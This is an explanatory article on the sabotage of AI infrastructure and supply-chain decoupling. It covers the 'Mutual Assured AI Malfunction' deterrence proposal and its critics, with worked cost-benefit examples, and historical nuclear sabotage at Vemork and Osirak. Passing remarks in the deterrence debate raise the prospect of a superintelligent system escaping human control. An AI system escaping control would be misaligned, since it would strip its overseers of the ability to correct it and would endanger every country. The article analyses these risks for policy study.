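# Sabotage of AI infrastructure and the division of AI supply chains into rival blocs

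## What AI depends on, and why rivals might attack it or cut it off

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment behind artificial intelligence: the chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that hold those chips, and the power stations, cables and factories that supply both. A few companies make the most advanced parts, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each rely on supplies that the other could withhold. As a result, a state may damage a rival's equipment, or states may stop selling each other the goods and sharing the knowledge that AI needs. Both have already begun in some form. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

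Sabotage is damage to a rival's equipment, software or supplies, whether covert or open, meant to stop or slow its work. An insider who corrupts a training run commits sabotage, and so does an air force that bombs a chip factory. An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or know-how to listed countries or buyers, or requires a licence for it. Export controls usually leave a rival's existing machines running but deny the rival new ones. As these rules accumulate, they can lead to fragmentation, the division of one world market and research community into blocs that trade and share less with each other. Decoupling is fragmentation between two countries, usually the United States and China.

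### From minerals to models

The AI supply chain begins with minerals. Silicon is plentiful, but chips and the machines that make them also need rare earth metals and minor metals such as gallium, and China refines most of the world's supply of both. Other countries have the raw materials. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium refining, so a determined buyer can create a second source, though a new refinery takes years to build.

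Chipmaking tools are much harder to replace. Leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced process in volume production at the time, require machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells these machines. American and Japanese firms are the leading makers of many other chipmaking tools. China has spent heavily on developing its own versions, but no Chinese factory is known to use an equivalent of ASML's machines in volume production.

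American companies design most AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia is the largest designer, and Google and Amazon design their own. China's best-known accelerators are Huawei's Ascend chips. Other companies manufacture the chips. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, largely in Taiwan, and a war over the island would threaten that supply for everyone. Samsung and Intel run competing factories, but a customer who switches has to rework the chip's design, which can take a year or more. To run at full speed, each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory mounted beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

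The finished chips go into data centres, where the United States has a long lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, tracks 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. It finds more large sites in the United States than in any other country. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, which SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee. Any rich country can build such a site if it can get the chips.

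Electricity is the most local link in the AI supply chain, since most countries run their own grids, but it cannot replace chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists eleven large sites as of early 2026. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had 474 megawatts (MW) and the computing capacity of about 168,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, while a site in Abilene, Texas, had 295 MW and the capacity of about 255,000. Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, got even less capacity from each megawatt than Zhangbei did, so location does not explain the difference. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) adds a link that most accounts leave out, the optical networks that connect data centres. Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells such networks, but training and serving models at scale do depend on them.

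The trained model at the end of the chain is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies on several continents. Destroying a data centre therefore does not necessarily destroy the model, but the owner loses compute, the processing capacity needed to run the model for users and train its successor.

### Two data centres

Project Rainier, in New Carlisle, Indiana, belongs to Amazon and serves the AI company Anthropic. Stargate Abilene, in Texas, serves OpenAI with chips that Oracle owns. Both are now larger than Clancy and Naugle's list shows. The table's estimates for autumn 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. For the newest buildings at each site, the estimates are based partly on how long earlier buildings took to start up.

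| | Project Rainier | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | 818,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| Capital cost | $39.3 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Computing buildings in operation | 18 | 8 |

An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so the number of physical chips at a site can be quite different. In October 2025, Amazon had about 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips running in Indiana, which Epoch AI counts as 300,000 H100 equivalents. At that ratio, the site now holds nearly 1.4 million chips. The power figures in the table exclude cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total power at about 1.3 times the computing load, which takes both sites past a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Abilene needs a plot larger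 than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity to supply the population of Seattle.

The water figures are the least certain of those published. Clancy and Naugle multiply each site's power by 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour, an average for specialised AI data centres, and get 458,110 litres for Project Rainier and 179,950 for Abilene. They give no unit of time, but the calculation yields litres per hour. The Project Rainier result is far too high because the site cools itself mainly with outside air. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, reports in a fact sheet that it uses no cooling water there from October to March. AWS withdrew 91.7 million litres in all of Indiana in 2025. For just the seven buildings running from late June of that year, the formula gives about 1.1 billion litres at full load. Abilene's figure relies on the same average, so it is also uncertain.

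Data centers are hard to protect because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems, Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). At Abilene, the eight computing buildings cover about 0.14 square miles, which Epoch AI puts at a tenth of the campus, so a defender has to protect far more than those buildings. The owner also cannot move or hide the site. Epoch AI, an outside group with no access to the grounds, can use images and public filings to estimate when individual buildings began operating.

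Intact chips may still be useless if the systems that support them fail. In a modern data hall, according to Epoch AI, liquid coolant runs through metal plates against the hot equipment and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. The chips need every stage of this cooling and the power supply to work at the same time. Damage can also spread from one system to another. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon reported direct physical damage, disrupted power, and water damage from its own fire suppression. Burying a data centre would shield it from some of this damage, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal for deterring AI races, estimates that doing so would cost several hundred billion dollars.

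Replacing a large data centre is slow. At the sites Epoch AI has followed, it takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, and an owner who has lost the chips must also buy new ones. Older data centres cannot readily take over the work, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, as Clancy and Naugle point out, and most older halls have neither the cooling nor the wiring for them. But no single site holds a dominant share of the world's compute. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of the power capacity that Epoch AI tracks, and a campus of many separate buildings may keep working if it loses one.

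### A model of rivalry over inputs

Clancy (University of Maryland) and Naugle (Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory) built their list of sites to support a theory of how states compete. They define AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and propose two ratios to measure it: the sovereign share of a country's total compute and the sovereign share of its most advanced models. They leave open how to count an American data centre full of chips made in Taiwan. Throughout the paper they compare AI to air forces, where a country that buys aircraft it cannot build stays dependent on the seller. By that logic, much American compute would not count as sovereign.

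The model is a diagram of causes and effects. Growth in AI raises demand for accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Shortages prompt investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay that differs for each input. A country with plenty of chips can therefore stall while it waits for new power stations. Clancy and Naugle then add an adversary that can try to degrade any input a state can build up, using force, cyber operations, economic pressure or propaganda. The state can do the same in return.

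Clancy and Naugle's analysis usefully lays out what states could do to each other, but it is weak evidence of what they will do. They assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that strategic competition follows. They run no simulation, and they leave out improvements that would let a country train a model with less hardware.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting both sabotage and rival blocs is a chain of claims, each of which could fail separately.

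1. AI capability rests on scarce physical inputs. If this is right, a country that loses chips, buildings or power should lose capability too, and for a long time. Recovery times after past attacks and embargoes bear on it. So does the extent to which victims make do with capacity elsewhere, more efficient training, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

2. Each power fears the other's lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from this fear when it predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Official strategy papers are easy to find and prove little. A government that gives up export earnings or risks retaliation to hold a rival back supplies better evidence.

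3. Each power closes its supply chain to the other. Trade figures and licensing rules can show whether this is happening. Whether closure feeds on itself is harder to establish. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, report that when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. A run of such responses would support the claim, and lasting exemptions or a revival of trade would count against it.

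4. Closure removes a shared interest that had restrained attack. The political scientist Joseph Nye has argued that states whose economies and information systems are entangled are less liable to attack each other, because they would damage themselves as well. The evidence to look for is whether attackers had a stake in what they hit. War muddies the test. Iran had little business with Amazon to lose in March 2026, but it was also fighting a war, which could explain the strikes by itself.

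5. Attack and closure both slow research. To test this, one has to compare the chips, models and scientific papers that a country produced with an estimate of what it would have produced otherwise, and that estimate is always open to dispute. Closure can also push the excluded side to invest at home, so an early loss may shrink later.

### Close ties as a means of coercion

The fourth claim treats commerce as a restraint, but Farrell and Newman give a reason to doubt that it is only a restraint. An older school, which they associate with Nye and Robert Keohane, held that global networks make countries depend on each other in roughly reciprocal ways, and that lopsided dependence would fade as the networks gained connections. Farrell and Newman argue that many networks instead become more lopsided. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, users gather where other users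 are, and traffic comes to flow through a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States.

A state with legal authority over a network hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes the general condition as one in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

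To exploit its position in a network, a state also needs institutions able to give the orders. With its European allies, the United States could both monitor SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, and cut countries off from it. It could also monitor the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for making its technology companies exclude another state. Some markets offer no such position. The oil market, for example, has so many sellers that no one controls a central point in it.

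Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet and mention chips only in passing. Their reasoning applies better to some parts of the AI supply chain than to others. ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and Chinese mineral refining look like hubs, but electricity does not. Where there is a hub, trade gives one side power over the other, and each use of that power gives the weaker side a reason to stop relying on the hub. Farrell and Newman add that less integrated states are harder to coerce in this way. This suggests, though they do not say so, that separation might reduce conflict, since two blocs that need nothing from each other have fewer ways to coerce each other and fewer resulting grievances.

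A state can hold back a rival without bombing anything by cutting off its chips, and a state that has lost this option may turn to sabotage instead. Separating the supply chains takes years, and for much of that time the weaker side still depends on supplies it expects to lose. This could make it cautious, or it could make it act before they run out.

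## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known argument that threatening sabotage could keep rivals from racing to build powerful AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to dominate it, because it could damage the rival's AI projects first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power dared attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

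### Why a state would attack a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, however competent the rival's developers are. If the rival kept control of the system, they argue, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps find a way to disarm other nuclear powers. If the rival lost control, the AI could threaten every country, including the one that built it.

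A state that is behind could try to catch up instead of threatening sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China trailed the United States by only about six months when they wrote, and that it could very likely steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a small gap could widen quickly once AI systems do all AI research, a process they call an intelligence recursion. A country that began a few months early might be far ahead before its rival could begin. Much of the case for MAIM depends on the gap widening this quickly. If progress stays gradual, a state that is slightly behind loses little by waiting and has no good reason to risk a war.

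Any two rivals could be in this position. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider what Washington would do if Beijing were in the lead. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

### The ladder and the rules

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on the rival's project. If alarmed by what it learns, it can covertly degrade the work. Their model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by kinetic strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

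In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating one step at a time. The rival gets several chances to back down, and an attacker who is unsure what will work can try milder methods first. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit whose policy researchers favour an international halt to frontier AI development.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes rules to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general one. They would build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, at first through espionage and later through inspections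 and checks on where chips are. They would also develop better means of cyber sabotage, so that they had an option to use before missiles.

Under the proposal, states should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who also work at MIRI, describe the narrow range of security this would allow. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival state to see what the project is doing and sabotage it.

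### What the authors predict and what they recommend

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten or sabotage a rival's bid for dominance even if nobody designs a system for it. It argues that MAIM already exists in rough form, because the leading projects need large, exposed data centres and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. It also recommends that governments keep projects vulnerable as the technology changes and agree on rules that make the standoff safer. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the prediction with the recommendation. A commenter on their essay who defends the paper grants that it could have been clearer.

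The prediction could be right and the recommendation still be bad, for instance if attacks on data centres led to nuclear war. Delaney later restated the prediction as three premises, using China and the United States as the example, and gave his own probability for each.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks, and the attacks set American AI back by at least six months (60%).
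3. If so, the United States backs down because it does not want to risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. Delaney's estimates also give a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step of the argument is more likely than not and still expect the whole to fail.

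There is some evidence against the premise about Chinese fears. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat. According to those reports, which Mazarr cites second-hand, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, and add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on it. They seem right about spying and preparation, but this does not show that a government is ready to carry out an attack, and a state that does not fear a rival's project has no reason to attack it.

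### When an attack would pay

A simple inequality sets out the choice. A state gains by attacking when

**(chance the rival succeeds) × (chance sabotage stops it) × (loss avoided) > expected cost of retaliation.**

The numbers in this example are invented. A state believes that its rival's project has a 50% chance of succeeding, and that it would lose 1,000 units if that happened. It believes that a missile strike has a 60% chance of ending the project permanently. It expects to lose 200 units from retaliation, which could represent a 5% chance of a war in which it would lose 4,000. The expected benefit of the strike is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 300 units, which is more than the expected loss of 200, so the state attacks.

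Suppose instead that a successful strike only delays the project by two years. The attacker can still avoid the loss if it uses the time to catch up or to negotiate a limit on both sides, and it estimates a 25% chance of doing so. The expected benefit drops to 75. The missiles do the same damage and provoke the same retaliation, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the delay were long enough to give the attacker at least a two-in-three chance of avoiding the loss.

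| Type of attack | Chance it works | Chance that this prevents the loss | Expected benefit | Expected cost of retaliation | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike that ends the project | 60% | 100% | 300 | 200 | Yes |
| Strike that delays the project | 60% | 25% | 75 | 200 | No |
| Covert cyberattack that delays it | 30% | 25% | 37.5 | 20 | Yes |

A covert cyberattack is less likely to work than a missile strike, but its downsides are small enough to make it worth trying. If sabotage mostly causes delay, the inequality therefore predicts a lot of covert interference and few missile strikes.

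Deterrence also depends on how the racing state sees the threat. Suppose that dominance would be worth 1,000 to that state, and that its project costs 50 and has a 50% chance of success. If the state expects a strike with a 60% chance of ending the project, its chance of success falls to 20%. The project's expected gain is then 200, still well above its cost, so the state continues. The strike would need a more than 90% chance of ending the project to bring the expected gain below the cost.

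Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection, without the arithmetic, in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if it ignored the threat and was attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope. Abecassis explains the problem by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means persuading it that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. MAIM is mostly a threat of denial. To make up for unreliable sabotage, the attacker would have to threaten other things that the rival values, which would make a wider war more likely.

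### Seeing a dangerous project in time

The attacker needs good intelligence to estimate its rival's chances accurately. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that states will watch chips and data centres while the important advances come from better algorithms. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers needed far less infrastructure than their American competitors, and its performance surprised senior officials in Washington.

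States could also see a threat where there is none. Arnold suggests that China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service, and that American analysts might misread this as a bid for superintelligence. Each side would know that the other could make such a mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to war, but they say the same is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to help by giving states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it see. The state could threaten the rival's other assets to get inspections, but governments tend to resist such blackmail.

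Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without their doctrine. But declaring a readiness to attack on suspicion adds to it, because any large project, even an innocent one, might then provoke a strike.

Visibility also depends on how AI develops. Barnett and Scher think it is probably high as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If a developer could reach a dangerous capability by training an existing model a little further, a rival might get no warning.

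### Drawing the line

Hendrycks's example of a red line, a threshold that would trigger an attack, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country can approach such a point in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Abecassis adds that this line leaves almost no margin, since superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to recognize that AIs were improving AI and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave enough time to act.

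They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", but no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. NATO has not published the exact point at which it would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

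These examples are less helpful than they seem, because everyone notices a national blackout and radar can track an aircraft, but a company can automate its research gradually and in private. Ambiguity about the response is tolerable when both sides can see the act. With AI research, the rival may be unsure both whether the act has occurred and what the response would be.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at things outsiders can measure, such as advanced chip production or the amount of compute in one place. Violations would then be easier to spot and stop, but states would also have to give up a lot of harmless AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to let ordinary development continue.

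### Could either side deny the other AI?

Sabotage is easiest while AI depends on a few huge sites. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this will last, because developers may learn to spread training across many locations, or a government may put its most important data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and that defending a project against every kind of attack would take time and money its builders need for the race.

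As the commenter who defends the paper suggests, a state could also threaten to attack a large underground data centre before its owner finishes it. This would protect the state's ability to carry out its threats, but it would considerably lengthen the list of provocations, since a country could then be attacked for trying to protect itself.

Exposed sites may still be hard to destroy in sufficient numbers. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert attacks are also limited because, as Abecassis notes, developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version, and operators can switch off machines before an attack spreads to most of them.

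In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued. He had yet to encounter a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game do not face real retaliation. Still, the results match what the inequality predicts when sabotage only delays a project.

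Growth in compute also reduces the effect of an attack over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country's compute doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving at new sites on schedule, the country will have 1.1 times its original compute after one year, instead of 2 times, and 3.1 times after two years, instead of 4. The government could also reassign surviving chips from ordinary customers to its leading laboratory. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to keep destroying new sites or hit the factories that make the chips, and either would mean a much larger war.

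Repeated sabotage may also become harder. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that each side will strengthen its defences until few usable methods remain. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper that favours deterrence over racing, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to divert resources from research to defence, and might avoid the methods its rivals fear most. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its projects, other states would learn something about its intentions. They also believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

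This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival and get it to negotiate. It is a weaker claim than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies, and it means the proposal depends on the two sides reaching an agreement during the delay that sabotage causes.

### Retaliation

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war. In the worked example, raising the chance of war from 5% to 10% doubles the expected loss from retaliation to 400. Even a strike that could permanently end the rival's project would then not be worth it.

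Critics and defenders also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. They concede that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as it did on nuclear strategy, where MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well shift, but a state that attacked before then would still look like the aggressor to most of the world, especially to the country it attacked.

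History gives only limited guidance, because most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime, as Barnett and Scher observe. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres did too, so they reveal little about what a state at peace would do to stop an AI project.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Each side could recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and know who had launched it. Each side's weapons would probably survive an attack and get through when used to retaliate. Weapons did not launch themselves, and both sides understood all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks four of these conditions and that the other three are doubtful. For example, they think that a state may not know who attacked it, and that AI systems might escape human control.

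Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before the rival's project is complete. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attribution matters less under MAIM because a state that expects its project to fail has reason to hesitate even if it would never learn who sabotaged it. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions often didn't fully match reality.

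The reply answers several of the seven points, but it leaves MAIM without the feature that made MAD stable. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side gaining from a first strike, since the victim could always hit back. A nervous government could therefore wait for better information. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because the rival may finish its project and then be able to block any attack. Rehman and colleagues warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

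### Other ways to the same end

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the promise with better intelligence and enough investment that neither falls far behind. He also proposes dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

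Mazarr's advice on how to build data centres is nearly the opposite of MAIM's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them exposed enough that a rival need not panic, while Mazarr wants them so well protected that attacking would gain a rival nothing. His advice is better if AI improves gradually, as he expects, because then no single project is worth a war. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, fortifying data centres might frighten a rival into attacking before the work was finished.

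Barnett and Scher start from MAIM but arrive at something closer to arms control. They think MAIM's stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level, which they call its breakout time. Inspections would help states see each other's projects. Dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as countries destroyed ships to limit their fleets under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, would lengthen the breakout time. They add that two governments that had stopped fearing each other might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

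## Sabotage of nuclear programmes: Vemork, Osirak and Natanz

The closest precedents for MAIM are attacks on nuclear programmes. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and producing these materials took most of the money the United States spent on its first bombs. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90%. At Vemork, Osirak and Natanz, the attackers targeted equipment that their rival needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium and could not easily replace.

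### Heavy water at Vemork, 1943–44

German physicists wanted to build a reactor that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons enough to allow a chain reaction in natural uranium. Norsk Hydro's works at Vemork, in Norway, was the only plant in the world that made heavy water in quantity, and Germany took control of it in 1940. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives the plant's original output as 10 kg a month. The company, now called Hydro, says output had reached 100 kg a month by early 1942.

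British soldiers tried to reach the Vemork plant by glider in November 1942, but both gliders crashed and the Gestapo executed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943, nine Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got inside and blew up the production cells. The Germans lost about 500 kg of heavy water, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017), or about five months' output at the 1942 rate. All the raiders escaped. By May the Germans had rebuilt the equipment and were making heavy water again.

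In November 1943, 140 American bombers attacked the Vemork plant. They killed 22 Norwegian civilians but did little damage to the heavy-water equipment, which was in the basement under layers of concrete and metal. The Germans stopped production anyway. According to the Nuclear Museum, they did so because they expected the raids to continue. *Notes on the history of nuclear physics* (Reader and Clark, 2013) quotes Knut Haukelid, one of the commandos, who wrote that Norsk Hydro's managers had convinced the Germans that making more heavy water was useless. In February 1944 Haukelid led a team that sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock towards Germany, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans.

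The commandos wrecked the equipment at Vemork and stopped production for about two months. Production ended for good after the bombing, even though the bombers barely damaged the equipment. The prospect of further attacks seems to have mattered more than the damage, which is roughly how MAIM's defenders expect a threat of sabotage to work. Popp and colleagues add that the Germans had considered a second production stage in Norway and dropped the idea because of the risk of sabotage. But by the time production ended, Germany no longer valued it very highly.

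Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a programme to build an atomic bomb. They estimate that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible by 1944 if a large, coordinated effort had begun by about mid-1940. The actual project was a study of nuclear energy on a budget of about 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled dropping the attempt to build a bomb by the autumn of 1942, on the physicists' advice. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the argument in Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* that the months lost at Vemork may well have prevented a German victory.

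Their figures from the American programme show how far Germany was from a bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at 300 kilowatts and used about 6,300 kg of heavy water, more than five years of output at Vemork's 1942 rate. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, so this one would have needed some 73 years to make the 6 kg in a single bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, had only about 1,400 kg of heavy water for his last experiment in 1945. Germany was also short of uranium. It made about 13,700 kg of the metal during the whole war, while one American pilot reactor took 100,000 kg.

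The Allies did not know most of this in early 1943, and sending nine men to stop a possible atomic bomb was a reasonable gamble. The later attacks are harder to defend, because signs of Speer's decision had reached the Allies, who kept them secret and continued the campaign, and because 40 people died in the bombing and on the ferry.

The attacks did not provoke Germany into a larger nuclear effort. Its leaders were already fighting a total war and had higher priorities. The Allies reacted more strongly, because the German project looked dangerous from outside although it was weak, and their fear helped to start a very large project of their own. *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025) summarises the historian Mark Walker's main argument that the German project mattered because the belief in a German bomb spurred the Allies to build one.

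### The Osirak reactor, 1981

Osirak was a 70-megawatt research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel tried covert sabotage first. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979 that damaged the reactor's core, and they may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. When the project continued, Israel attacked openly. On 7 June 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started up, and all of them returned.

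Iraq never rebuilt Osirak. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France did not supply one.

Many American and Israeli officials credit the raid with keeping nuclear weapons from Saddam Hussein. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid only delayed Saddam, but just long enough for the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end the programme.

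Both claims assume that the reactor would otherwise have given Iraq a bomb. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kg, and the last column shows that amount divided by each estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | under 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
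| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to obtain enough material for a single warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Evading inspections would have been difficult. Producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site constantly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, visited regularly. Secret production would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could withhold. Critics replied that Iraq could block visits or black out the cameras, as it did in January 1981, using its war with Iran as an excuse. David Albright, an American physicist, and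 Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote in 1998 that the Iraqis had believed they could cheat. Hamza later conceded that cheating with that reactor was difficult.

Reiter's case against the 15-year figure is strong, but Israel had reasons to worry. In 1975 Saddam publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and according to Reiter, he ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979.

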